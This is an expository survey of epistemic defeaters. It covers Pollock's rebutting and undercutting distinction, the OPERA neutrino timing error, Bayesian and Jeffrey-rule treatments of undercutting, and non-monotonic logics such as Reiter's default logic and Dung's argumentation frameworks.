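Under Pollock's general definition, if E is a reason to believe H, then D defeats that support if and only if E and D together are not a reason to believe H. *Defeat Reconsidered* (Chandler 2013) shows that this has an odd consequence when D is also, on its own, a reason to believe H. The condition for D to defeat E's support is then the same as the condition for E to defeat D's, so either each defeats the other or neither does.

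In real cases, one piece of evidence can undermine another without being undermined by it. For example, the pollster might receive a memo reporting that her respondents flipped coins, but that the same 1,000 people later filled in secret practice ballots carefully, and that 87 percent of those ballots were Republican. The memo makes her poll worthless but gives her a better reason for the same conclusion. The poll does not weaken the memo. Yet the poll and the memo together are a reason to believe the conclusion, so by Pollock's definition the memo is not a defeater.

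Moretti and Piazza call evidence of this kind a *justifying defeater*. Pollock's test is whether the person has any reason left to believe the conclusion, but defeat concerns whether a particular reason can still justify that belief. A natural repair is to ask whether the pollster could justifiably base her belief on her own poll while aware of the memo. She could not, so the memo defeats the poll. The poll does not defeat the memo, because she could justifiably base her belief on the memo while aware of her poll. This repair changes the general definition but keeps the distinction between rebutting and undercutting.

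### Whether undercutting requires a belief about one's own basis

Sturgeon raises a deeper objection. He accepts that undercutting exists but argues that it never works simply by attacking the link between a reason and a conclusion. His best-known example is a milk taster who does not realize that she relies partly on smell. In McGrath's version, revised to avoid a complication, the taster thinks she judges milk by taste alone but actually judges it by smell alone. She smells a batch and concludes it is fine. She then receives misleading information that she is hallucinating smells at random.

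The taster now has a reason to deny that she would have this smell experience only if the milk were fine, so she has an undercutting defeater by the simplified version of Pollock's definition. But Sturgeon and McGrath think she can rationally keep her belief, because as far as she can tell, it isn't based on smell.

Sturgeon concludes that undercutting requires two beliefs. The belief that a source is untrustworthy about P undercuts a person's belief in P if and only if she also thinks that her belief in P comes from that source, whether or not it actually does. A rebutting defeater works on its own. Melis (2016) defends a similar view in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*. On his account, an undercutter suggests that something was wrong with the source of a justification or with the process that produced it, and it works through the person's commitment to having relied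 on that source or process.

If undercutting always needs this second belief, philosophers have overlooked it, and Sturgeon uses an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington to explain why. A burglar plans to break into a house only if it has no alarm, and he is nearly certain that he will spot an alarm if there is one. Before he looks, he thinks he will probably break in if there is no alarm and probably won't if there is one. Then he looks and seems to see an alarm. As David Lewis pointed out in an unpublished reply to Edgington, whether an alarm is there should now make no difference to how likely the burglar thinks he is to break in. An alarm could affect his decision only through what he saw, and he has finished looking. To see this, the burglar has to keep track of how he formed his opinion about the alarm. Sturgeon thinks that people record the sources of their opinions so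 routinely that they do not notice doing it.

Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects both the objection to Pollock and the supposed contrast between rebutting and undercutting defeat. Suppose that one source justifies a person's belief that P, and another justifies her belief that not-P to the same degree. The second might defeat the first automatically, or only if she believes, perhaps with justification, that the two are equally strong. Sturgeon has to take the first view to keep his contrast, but Casullo sees no reason to require a belief about one's own justification for undercutting and not for rebutting.

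Casullo also thinks that Sturgeon's principle gives the wrong results. As Moretti and Piazza explain, he would amend it to depend on whether the person has some reason to think that her belief comes from the untrustworthy source. This is an improvement, because on Sturgeon's version the pollster could protect her conclusion from the news about the coin flips just by having no opinion about why she holds it.

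McGrath agrees with Sturgeon that rebutting works on its own. Young children and animals can presumably respond to conflicting evidence even if they have no beliefs about how strong it is. But McGrath thinks Sturgeon is right about undercutting only where a belief comes straight from experience. The pollster *infers* her conclusion from a premise, the poll result. The coin flips give her a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion, which makes the inference inappropriate whatever she thinks about her own mind. The milk taster comes to believe that the milk is fine directly from her experience, without using it as a premise. Doubts about her sense of smell give her a reason to drop the belief only if she thinks it came from smelling the milk. McGrath calls this *higher-order defeat*, which occurs when a person has reason to think that she formed, or would form, her belief unreliably.

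Four cases separate the accounts:

| Case | Pollock's simplified definition | Sturgeon | McGrath |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pollster knows that she relies on the poll and learns of the coin flips | Undercutting | Undercutting | Undercutting |
| The pollster wrongly thinks that she relies on something else and learns of the coin flips | Undercutting | No defeat | Undercutting |
| The taster relies on smell but thinks that she relies on taste, and hears that her smell is unreliable | Undercutting | No defeat | No defeat |
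| The same taster hears instead that her taste is unreliable | No defeat | Undercutting | Higher-order defeat |

Under Casullo's amendment, the result in the middle two cases depends on whether the person has some reason to suspect what she is really relying on. The case descriptions omit this detail.

The confused pollster is the hardest case for Sturgeon. McGrath argues that people are responsible for the basis their belief actually has, even if they think it has a different one. The confused pollster may well have other information that makes her conclusion probable, but her belief still rests on a worthless poll, much as the neighbour's belief in rain rested on a horoscope. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) argues that a belief can fail to be rational in at least two ways, and that whether undercutting requires a belief about one's basis depends on which kind of failure is at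 issue.

Someone who sees what looks like an eggplant, and then learns that the area is full of fake ones, should stop believing that it is an eggplant. If she formed the belief straight from experience, then on McGrath's account the news could defeat it only with the help of a belief about how her own mind works. McGrath finds that implausible, since the news is about the area, not about her. He therefore suggests that she infers "this is an eggplant" from "this looks like an eggplant", and that much of what people learn from testimony also involves inference. But anyone who is confident that people see eggplants without inferring anything can conclude instead that evidence about fakes undercuts experience directly, and that McGrath's account is wrong about beliefs formed straight from experience.

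### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A famous result in physics lost its support first to an undercutting defeater and then to a rebutting one. The OPERA experiment detected neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, after they had travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The trip takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million.

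The team put the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty, from possible errors in the equipment and method, at 7.4. The combined uncertainty is about 10 nanoseconds, which places the result six standard deviations from zero. If the errors followed a normal distribution and the team had allowed for all of them, an arrival this early would occur by chance only about once in a billion tries.

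This was a prima facie reason to believe that neutrinos can travel faster than light, but there was already rebutting evidence. Einstein's theory of relativity had a long record of success, and observations of neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had shown that their speed was within two parts in a billion of the speed of light. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be right if a neutrino's speed depended on its energy. The OPERA team offered no explanation and went on looking for unknown errors.

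The odds formula shows why that was sensible. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a complicated timing system has an unknown fault that would make neutrinos seem this early. The result is then at most 1,000 times as probable for her if neutrinos outrun light as if they don't. If she began at odds of a million to 1 against faster-than-light neutrinos, her odds should still be at least 1,000 to 1 against them. The one-in-a-billion figure does not change this, because it applies only if no such fault exists.

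The timing system had a fault. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried a time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock. In 2006, the team had measured the delay along this path as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012, they had traced the increase to an optical cable that was not properly connected. Too little light was reaching the receiver, so it responded late, which delayed the clock signal and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. When the team restored the connection, the delay returned to its old value.

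A loose cable undercuts the 2011 result because it could have led the team to record an early arrival even if the neutrinos had travelled at exactly the speed of light. It is not evidence about how fast neutrinos travel. Pollock, Sturgeon and McGrath would all count it as undercutting evidence, because the team calculated the speed from an explicit list of delays and knew they were relying on that list.

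Adam and colleagues had compared neutrinos detected by day and by night, in different seasons, and from stronger and weaker beams, and found no significant differences. These checks could not have revealed the fault, because it affected all the data equally.

Evidence that the cable had come loose only in December 2011, after the experiment had collected its data, would have defeated this defeater and reinstated the original result. The team ruled out this later date using muons, particles from cosmic rays that had passed through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times had shifted abruptly around August 2008, stayed constant for more than three years, and shifted back when the team reconnected the cable. The shift of 73.2 ± 9 nanoseconds matched the extra delay in the fibre. The fault had therefore been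 present throughout the period that the 2011 analysis covered.

The team also found that an oscillator in the master clock ran slightly fast. This made some neutrinos seem to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds later than they did, which partly offset the effect of the cable. Because the team knew the size of both errors, they could correct the measurement instead of discarding it, and use the same data as evidence about the neutrinos' true speed. If they had known only that something was wrong with the clock, the data would have been little evidence either way.

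The rebutting evidence came from ICARUS, a separate detector at Gran Sasso that observed neutrinos from the same source. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported a first measurement in March. In May, CERN sent neutrinos in short, specially timed bunches, which allowed a more precise test. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector in the CNGS beam* (ICARUS Collaboration, 2012) reported 25 detections, in which the neutrinos arrived on average 0.10 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 2.39. This agreed with both the speed of light and the earlier ICARUS result. It also excluded, at 90 percent confidence, any speed more than 1.35 parts in a million above that of light. OPERA had reported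 25 parts in a million.

Finding the loose cable would, on its own, have returned physicists to the evidence they had before September 2011, which already weighed heavily against faster-than-light neutrinos. If they had obtained the ICARUS measurement but not found the cable, they would have had two careful measurements that could not both be right, with no known fault in either.

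## Whether probabilities can represent undercutting

Some philosophers define an undercutting defeater, such as the news of OPERA's loose cable, by its effect on probabilities. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, take Richard Swinburne as representative of the approach. For Swinburne, an undercutting defeater leaves a belief as likely to be true as it would be without the evidence that first supported it, while a rebutting defeater makes the belief probably false. If E raises the probability of H, then D undercuts that support when

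P(H | E and D) ≈ P(H).

The two sides need only be roughly equal, because D may slightly shift the probability of H by itself. If the proposal is correct, conditionalization already handles undercutting, and someone with sensible conditional probabilities would need no further rules about defeaters.

### A red widget under red light

In the standard example, a factory visitor sees a widget on a conveyor belt. It looks red, so she concludes that it is red. An employee then tells her that red lamps are lighting the belt. Pollock calls this kind of information an undercutting defeater.

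Suppose that 20 percent of widgets are red, that red lamps light the belt 1 percent of the time, and that the lighting has nothing to do with which widgets come along. Red widgets always look red. Other widgets look red 1 percent of the time in ordinary light and always in red light. Out of 100,000 widgets, the visitor should expect these numbers:

| | Looks red | Does not look red |
|---|---|---|
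| Red widget, ordinary light | 19,800 | 0 |
| Red widget, red light | 200 | 0 |
| Other widget, ordinary light | 792 | 78,408 |
| Other widget, red light | 800 | 0 |

Before she looks, the probability that the widget is red is 0.2. Of the 21,592 widgets that look red, 20,000 are red, so seeing that it looks red raises the probability to about 0.93. Of the widgets that look red, 1,000 are under red light, and 200 of those are red, so learning that the widget is under red light returns the probability to 0.2.

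The lighting was irrelevant to the colour at the start, since 20 percent of widgets are red in either light. It becomes relevant once the visitor conditionalizes on the widget's looking red. Among widgets that look red, 1 percent of the red ones are in red light, compared with about half of the others. The news about the lamps can therefore lower the probability that the widget is red.

### Separating the two kinds of defeat

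The truck in Ruth's street does not fit Swinburne's formula. It undercut the wet street as evidence of rain and was also evidence against rain, so it lowered the probability of rain below its prior.

In *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, Dutant and Littlejohn describe the two kinds of defeater with inequalities. An undercutting defeater moves the probability of H back towards its prior but not below it, which allows for partial undercutting. A rebutting (or "opposing") defeater makes not-H more probable, given the evidence the person already has. But news of the red lamps meets that condition too, because once the visitor has seen the widget, it raises the probability that the widget isn't red from about 0.07 to 0.8.

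To keep the two effects apart, one has to ask what the new information would do in the absence of the original evidence. This suggests a pair of tests:

- D rebuts H if P(H | D) is lower than P(H).
- D undercuts E's support for H if E supports H less strongly in the presence of D than in its absence.

One piece of information can pass both tests. Learning about the truck lowers the probability of rain from 0.36 to 0.2 by itself, and learning that the street is wet then does not raise it. Some information supports H by itself but defeats it when combined with other evidence, like the second medicine in the earlier example.

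For a case of rebutting without undercutting, suppose that the factory's delivery note lists the widget as blue. Such a note is ten times as probable if the widget isn't red as if it is, however the widget looks and whatever the lighting. The four cases then compare as follows:

| New information (D) | P(H) | P(H given D) | P(H given E) | P(H given E and D) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamps | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.20 | Undercuts |
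| Delivery note | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.56 | Rebuts |
| Ruth's truck | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Does both |
| Second medicine | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Undercuts and reverses |

The test for undercutting requires a measure of how strongly E supports H, and Bayesians disagree about which to use. Baker-Hytch and Benton list three popular ones: the difference between the new and old probabilities, the ratio of new to old, and the likelihood ratio. In the delivery note case, each gives a different answer. Without the note, the look raises the probability of red by 0.73, but with the note it raises it by only 0.53, so by the difference measure the note undercuts the look. The look multiplies the probability by 4.6 without the note and by 23 with it, so by the ratio measure the note strengthens the look's support. The likelihood ratio is about 50 in both cases, so by that measure the note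 leaves the support unchanged.

The last answer is the sensible one, since the visitor learns nothing from the note about how well looks indicate colour. This is a good reason to prefer the likelihood ratio here, but it relies on a judgment about undercutting that comes from outside the formula.

Even with the likelihood ratio, the test counts some harmless information as a defeater. Suppose a friend says that the library is closed today, which raises the probability that it is closed from 0.1 to 0.9. The librarian then says the same and adds that she was the friend's source. The probability is now 0.95, with or without the friend's report. Because the report no longer adds anything, the test counts the librarian's statement as undercutting it. But her statement makes the report redundant without discrediting it, since she has confirmed that the friend was right and had a good source.

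The same problem affects the pollster's memo, which reported both that her respondents had flipped coins and that their secret ballots favoured the Republicans. The test correctly implies that the memo undercuts the poll, even though the conclusion stays probable. But the memo gives less additional support for the conclusion to someone who already trusts the poll than to someone who has not seen it. The test therefore also implies that the poll partly undercuts the memo, which seems wrong.

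### The same probabilities with different causes

The library case suggests a general objection. How one piece of evidence affects another depends on what causes what, and the probabilities of three propositions may not capture this. A case with the same probabilities as the factory case shows the problem.

A sailor has a barometer whose needle points to "storm" whenever the air pressure is low or middling. Over 100,000 days, the pressure is low on 20,592, and 19,800 of those days have storms. It is middling on 1,000, of which 200 have storms. On the remaining 78,408 days it is high, and there are no storms. If the needle points to "storm", the probability of a storm is 20,000/21,592, or about 0.93. If the sailor then hears from a weather station that the pressure is middling, the probability drops to 0.2, which is also the proportion of all days that have storms.

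Every entry in the factory table stays the same if "storm" replaces "red", "the needle points to storm" replaces "looks red", and "middling pressure" replaces "red light". Therefore, no test that uses only the probabilities of these three propositions and their combinations can distinguish the cases.

The causes are different, however. The red lamps affect how the widgets look but not their actual colour. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and the needle is working normally. The needle was evidence of storms only because it indicated the pressure, which the sailor now knows directly. On this view, the weather report *screens off* the needle, and screening off is a different kind of defeat from both rebutting and undercutting.

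A defender of the probabilistic account can deny that there is a third kind of defeat. By Pollock's simplified definition, both cases are undercutting, because the sailor has reason to deny that the needle would point to "storm" only if a storm were coming. She can also distinguish the lamps from the weather report by assigning probabilities to more propositions. News of low pressure would have raised the probability of a storm to 0.96, and news of high pressure would have lowered it to zero, but news about the lighting alone would not move the probability of red from 0.2.

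Adding propositions does not always work. Suppose that A causes B and B causes C. A and C may then be correlated but independent once B is known. The same pattern can occur if B causes both A and C. These two arrangements can agree on every probability involving A, B and C, and differ only in what would happen if someone intervened to change B. The change would affect A in the second arrangement but not in the first. The defender could assign probabilities to claims about such interventions, but these would describe opinions about causes, so her account would still rely on causes.

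Her best answer is that the difference need not affect how confident anyone should be. The visitor and the sailor should both go from 0.93 to 0.2, and the ordinary rule gives this result. Probabilities can represent how far undercutting lowers a person's confidence, even if they don't always show what kind of defeat occurred or why.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

All these calculations assume that the person conditionalizes on something and so becomes certain of it. The visitor became certain that the widget *looks* red. If she had treated "the widget is red" as her evidence, she could not have given it up later, because conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. Baker-Hytch and Benton note that anyone who counts more than appearances as evidence has this problem, including those who hold that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. Dutant and Littlejohn find the same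 problem in the case of someone who sees beer in the fridge, infers that their partner has been shopping, and later discovers that there was no beer.

Jeffrey's rule, which averages over possibilities according to how likely each now seems, avoids the need for certainty. A glance at a jellybean in dim light might raise the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, without making the person certain of anything. Let P stand for the old probabilities and Q for the new ones, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If experience directly changes the probabilities of these possibilities, the new probability of any proposition H should be

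Q(H) = P(H | E₁) Q(E₁) + P(H | E₂) Q(E₂) + …

The formula uses the old conditional probabilities, so it assumes *rigidity*, which means that Q(H | E₁) = P(H | E₁), and likewise for every other member of the partition. In the dim glance example, the jellybean's being red should indicate just as much about its flavour after the glance as before. Rigidity is a substantial assumption. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) start from the principle that people should make their degrees of belief as accurate as possible. They show that Jeffrey's rule violates this principle unless one assumes rigidity, and that without rigidity the principle leads to a different rule.

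### Weisberg's problem

Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, shows that rigidity seems to make undercutting impossible for beliefs that come straight from experience. Suppose the visitor's look directly raises her probability that the widget is red (R) from 0.2 to 0.93, with R and not-R as the partition. Let L be the claim that red lamps are lighting the belt. The argument has four steps.

1. Before the look, lighting and colour are independent, so P(L | R) = P(L | not-R) = P(L) = 0.01.
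2. By rigidity, these conditional probabilities stay the same after the look. Hence Q(L | R) = Q(L | not-R) = 0.01.
3. By the theorem on total probability, Q(L) = 0.01 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.01.
4. By Bayes' theorem, Q(R | L) = Q(L | R) × Q(R) / Q(L) = 0.01 × 0.93 / 0.01 = 0.93.

The visitor will therefore remain 93 percent sure that the widget is red when she learns about the lamps. Whatever the numbers, if the lighting was independent of the colour before she looked, it stays independent afterwards, so learning about the lighting cannot lower the probability that the widget is red. It could do so only if red lighting had already been evidence that the widget was not red, and then it would be a rebutting defeater.

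Weisberg found a related difficulty about the order of experiences. The visitor should presumably reach the same opinion about the colour if she hears about the lamps before she looks. Hartry Field had suggested in 1978 that each experience multiplies the odds on the relevant proposition by a fixed number, which makes the order irrelevant. But as David Christensen objected, the look then supports red just as strongly for someone who already knows about the lamps. A theorem that Carl Wagner published in 2002 implies that, under fairly mild conditions, two updates by Jeffrey's rule on the same partitions give the same result in either order only if each multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders, as in Field's proposal.

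Weisberg illustrates this with a look at a jellybean that raises the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9. This multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. Someone who has already noticed the tinted lighting, and whose probability is still 0.1, would have to apply the same factor, which would also take them to 0.9. Weisberg concludes that followers of Jeffrey's rule must choose between two attractive principles: that order should not matter in such cases, and that what an experience supports should depend on one's background beliefs.

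### Describing the input as an appearance

The most obvious reply is that the visitor should update on "the widget looks red" instead of on the widget's colour. The factory table does this, and the news about the lamps then undercuts the belief that the widget is red, as it should. Since neither lighting nor colour is an input to this update, rigidity does not keep them independent of each other.

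Weisberg answers that doubt can arise about appearances too. The visitor might get a call from a neurology laboratory telling her she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. Before she looked, the call would have had no bearing on whether the widget would look red to her. By the four-step argument, it still has no bearing afterwards, so it cannot reduce her confidence that the widget looked red. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* makes the same point with a drug that impairs such judgments. Falling back on "the widget appears to appear red" does not help, because that claim is open to the same kind of defeater.

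This objection works only if people can be wrong about how things look to them in the relevant way. Someone who thinks that a few simple judgments about appearances are immune to undercutting need not accept it, as both Weisberg and Gallow acknowledge. In the factory example, the immune beliefs would be modest ones about how things look, and later evidence could still defeat any belief about the widget itself.

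Baker-Hytch and Benton raise a different difficulty. They doubt that anyone could come to *know* that the widget is red just by updating on how it looks, because this cannot favour a red widget over a misleading appearance. Before the visitor looks, "the widget is red" is about 12.6 times as probable as "the widget is not red but looks red" (20,000 cases against 1,592). Seeing that it looks red rules out only the widgets that don't look red, so the ratio stays the same. If only 90 percent of red widgets looked red, the ratio would fall to about 11.3, though the probability of red would still rise from 0.2 to 0.92.

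The difficulty is less serious for rational belief. The visitor can be confident because she already had reason to think misleading appearances were rare. But the argument is a problem for philosophers who think an experience can justify a belief without any such prior opinion.

### Choosing a finer partition

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. In the factory, seeing a widget that looks red *should* change the probability of red lamps given that the widget isn't red, from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Red and not-red are therefore the wrong partition. The visitor can instead apply the rule to the four combinations of colour and lighting:

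| | Before the look | After the look |
|---|---|---|
| Red, ordinary light | 0.198 | 0.917 |
| Red, red light | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Not red, ordinary light | 0.792 | 0.037 |
| Not red, red light | 0.008 | 0.037 |

With these figures, the probability of red is about 0.93. If she then learns that the light is red, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability returns to 0.2. Jeffrey's rule is therefore compatible with undercutting.

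The problem, as Weisberg had anticipated, is that any change of opinion satisfies Jeffrey's rule if the partition consists of every complete possibility the person distinguishes. The substantive question is then how to choose the new probabilities, and the rule gives no instructions for that. Jeffrey thought that involuntary psychological processes supply them, so they are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, because someone who becomes more confident in Marxism in response to smelling strawberries is surely making a mistake.

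The philosopher Brian Miller accepts this division of labour. He argues that conditionalization is only part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part, which determines what the experience directly changes, need not preserve independence. This removes the contradiction between Bayesian updating and undercutting, and it means that a theory of undercutting for perceptual beliefs has to come largely from this other part.

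### Gallow's revised rule

Gallow offers a rule for this missing part. He proposes that an experience can supply different evidence depending on which background theory is true. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is trick lighting, which can make things look any colour, she has no evidence about the cube's colour. She does not know which situation she is in, so she should update separately within each theory and then average the results according to how probable she thought the theories were:

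new P(H) = P(H | T₁ and E₁) P(T₁) + P(H | T₂ and E₂) P(T₂) + …

Here E₁ is the evidence she has if theory T₁ is true, and so on. Suppose Sabeen gives normal lighting a probability of 0.9 and thinks the cube is equally likely to be red or green. After she looks, her probability for red is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If she then learns the lighting is a trick, it returns to 0.5. The rule also covers the mind-altering drug, which counts as another theory, one where the experience supplies no evidence.

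Simply conditionalizing on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" would not work. That rules out a green cube in normal light, which had a probability of 0.45, so the probability of normal lighting falls from 0.9 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Sabeen would become more suspicious of the lighting just because the cube looked red, although she thought trick lighting was no more likely to make it look red than green. She would become equally suspicious if it looked green. A bookmaker could exploit this by selling her, for $99, a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buying it back for $90 whatever colour she sees.

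Gallow's rule has problems of its own. It never changes the probabilities of the background theories in response to how something looks. That is correct in Sabeen's case but wrong in the factory, where red lamps make every widget look red. Seeing a widget that looks red should therefore raise the probability of red lamps from 1 percent to about 4.6 percent, but the rule would leave it at 1 percent. Applying the rule to several experiences in turn can also give results that depend on their order.

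Gallow repairs both faults. A person keeps her initial probabilities and applies the rule to all her experiences together, instead of updating and discarding the old figures, so the order of the experiences no longer matters. She also compares how well the theories predicted the evidence she has under all of them, so that experience can bear on the theories. In the factory, her evidence under both theories about the lighting includes the fact that the widget looks red, and she can use that fact to raise the probability of red lamps to 4.6 percent. The repaired rule is much more complicated, and someone must still specify what evidence an experience provides under each theory.

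The original version of Gallow's rule is also closer to Jeffrey's than it appears. Jeffrey's rule also makes Sabeen 95 percent confident that the cube is red if it is applied to three possibilities with new probabilities of 0.9 for "normal light and red", 0 for "normal light and green" and 0.1 for "trick light". Gallow's formula supplies those three numbers, whereas Jeffrey left it to psychology to explain where they come from.

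## Logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn

Every rule for updating probabilities needs some probabilities to start from, and people often have none. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, even without knowing what share of birds fly, and will withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. From the 1970s on, researchers in artificial intelligence built logics that describe this kind of reasoning without numbers.

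Artificial intelligence researchers needed logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn because they were trying to give machines everyday knowledge. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in 1969 that a program that plans actions has to presume that an event leaves most things unchanged and that an action will succeed once a few main conditions hold. Databases rely on a similar presumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic, revised in 2024, a travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and concludes that there is none.

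Deductive logic handles such knowledge badly. Suppose a program contains the sentences "all birds fly", "no penguins fly" and "all penguins are birds". Adding that Tweety is a penguin produces a contradiction, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. Changing the first sentence to "all birds except penguins fly" removes the contradiction, but the program cannot derive that a particular bird flies until it has proved that the bird is not a penguin. The rule would also need exceptions for ostriches, kiwis, chicks and birds with broken wings, and nobody could complete the list.

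The new logics start instead from the premises that birds *normally* fly, that penguins normally do not, and that all penguins are birds. A successful logic should yield the conclusion that Tweety flies if we know only that Tweety is a bird, but that Tweety does not fly if we add that Tweety is a penguin, while keeping all three premises.

### Default logic

Raymond Reiter's *default logic*, published in 1980, adds special rules of inference to ordinary logic. Each rule, or *default*, has three parts, written A : B / C. Anyone who has established the prerequisite A, and whose conclusions do not contradict the justification B, may conclude C. The rule about birds is

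bird : flies / flies.

In other words, if Tweety is a bird, and nothing one has concluded rules out its flying, one may conclude that it flies. A default like this one, whose justification and conclusion are the same, is called *normal*.

The definition is circular, because a person's conclusions include those that come from the defaults themselves. Reiter dealt with this by defining an *extension*, a set of conclusions that a person could reasonably end up with. To find one, we guess a set E and check it. We start with the facts and keep adding logical consequences and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite has been reached and whose justification E does not contradict. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

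Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. The set containing "bird", "flies" and their logical consequences passes the check, because nothing in it contradicts "flies", so the default applies and yields "flies". The set containing only "bird" and its consequences fails, because it doesn't contradict "flies" either, so the default would add "flies", which is not in the set.

If Tweety is a penguin and we add the default "penguin : does not fly / does not fly", there are two extensions. In one, Tweety flies, which blocks the penguin rule. In the other, Tweety does not fly, which blocks the bird rule. Reiter's original default logic does not rank these extensions. John Horty's later version gives some defaults priority over others, and putting the penguin rule first leaves only the extension in which Tweety does not fly.

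One can also rewrite the rule about birds as "bird : not a penguin / flies". The fact that Tweety is a penguin then contradicts the justification, so the rule no longer applies. Rules of this kind can represent undercutting defeaters. For example, "looks red : the light is not red / is red" stops applying under red lamps, though the lamps are no reason to think the widget is some other colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, default logic cannot represent undercutting defeaters. That is true of normal defaults, which only a reason to reject the conclusion can block. However, whoever writes a rule like the one about red light must foresee the defeater.

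Some sets of defaults have no extension. One example is a single default with no prerequisite, the justification "Tweety flies" and the conclusion "Tweety does not fly". If a candidate extension E does not contain "Tweety does not fly", the default applies and adds it, so E is not an extension. If E does contain that sentence, the default cannot apply and nothing else could have added it, so E is not an extension in this case either. Normal defaults always have at least one extension.

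When there are several extensions, a *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever appears in any of them, while a *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

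Skepticism gives a worse result in a case that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The defaults are that guns stay loaded and people stay alive. The obvious conclusion is that the victim dies, but it is also consistent to suppose that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each story breaks one default, and none of the logics of the time gave grounds for preferring the first. This was embarrassing because researchers had wanted these logics precisely for reasoning about what stays the same. Later versions added information about causes.

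### Arguments that attack other arguments

Pollock worked with whole arguments instead of sets of conclusions. Suppose Tweety's keeper says the bird flies, and an equally reliable vet says it does not. Neither conclusion is warranted unless another undefeated argument settles the matter. Pollock called this *collective defeat*.

An argument can also defeat itself. In Pollock's example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, which is a reason to think that it is pink. But Robert's colour vision becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so if the elephant is pink, his report is no reason to think so. Pollock rejected all self-defeating arguments and did not let them defeat other arguments. Without the second part of this rule, someone could combine the contradictory statements of the keeper and the vet, derive that it will not rain tomorrow, since anything follows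 from a contradiction, and so cast doubt on a sound weather forecast.

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung showed how much one can work out from the attacks alone, ignoring what the arguments contain. Consider three arguments:

- A: Tweety is a bird, so it flies.
- B: The label on Tweety's cage reads "penguin", so Tweety is a penguin and does not fly.
- C: The zoo's records show that the label belongs on another cage, so it is no guide to what Tweety is.

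C attacks B, and B attacks A. A does not attack B, because we assume that information about penguins takes priority over information about birds. Dung called an argument *acceptable* relative to a set of arguments if the set attacks each of the argument's attackers. The *grounded extension* is the set we reach by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with all the arguments acceptable relative to it, until the set stops changing.

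| Arguments available | First round | Second round | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Tweety flies |
| A and B | B | B | Tweety does not fly |
| A, B and C | C | A and C | Tweety flies |

With all three arguments available, only C is accepted in the first round, since nothing attacks it. A is accepted in the second round, because C attacks A's only attacker. B is never accepted, because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. A third round changes nothing. The procedure therefore gives an exact account of reinstatement, in which A is accepted, then defeated, then accepted again as the evidence grows.

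The keeper's and the vet's arguments attack each other, so neither is accepted in the first round and the grounded extension is empty, as Pollock's collective defeat requires. Dung also defined *preferred extensions*, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and attack all their attackers. The keeper's argument forms one and the vet's forms another, much like the two extensions in default logic. Dung proved that if a graph has no endless chain of attacks (a cycle counts as one), it has just one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one.

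Dung's and Pollock's theories treat self-defeating arguments differently. Under Dung's definitions, an argument that attacks itself can never be accepted, but it can still prevent another argument that it attacks from being accepted. To get Pollock's result, one must remove self-defeating arguments before applying Dung's procedure.

Preferred extensions also leave a choice about what skeptics should accept. Suppose one expert identifies a distant bird as a finch and another says it is a sparrow. Finches and sparrows both fly, so each preferred extension contains an argument that the bird flies, but the two extensions share no argument for that conclusion. Logicians call this a *floating conclusion*. Horty accepts such conclusions when having an answer matters more than avoiding a mistake, and would avoid them when mistakes have serious consequences. His caution is sensible because at least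 one of the experts is wrong, and both may be.

### The most normal cases

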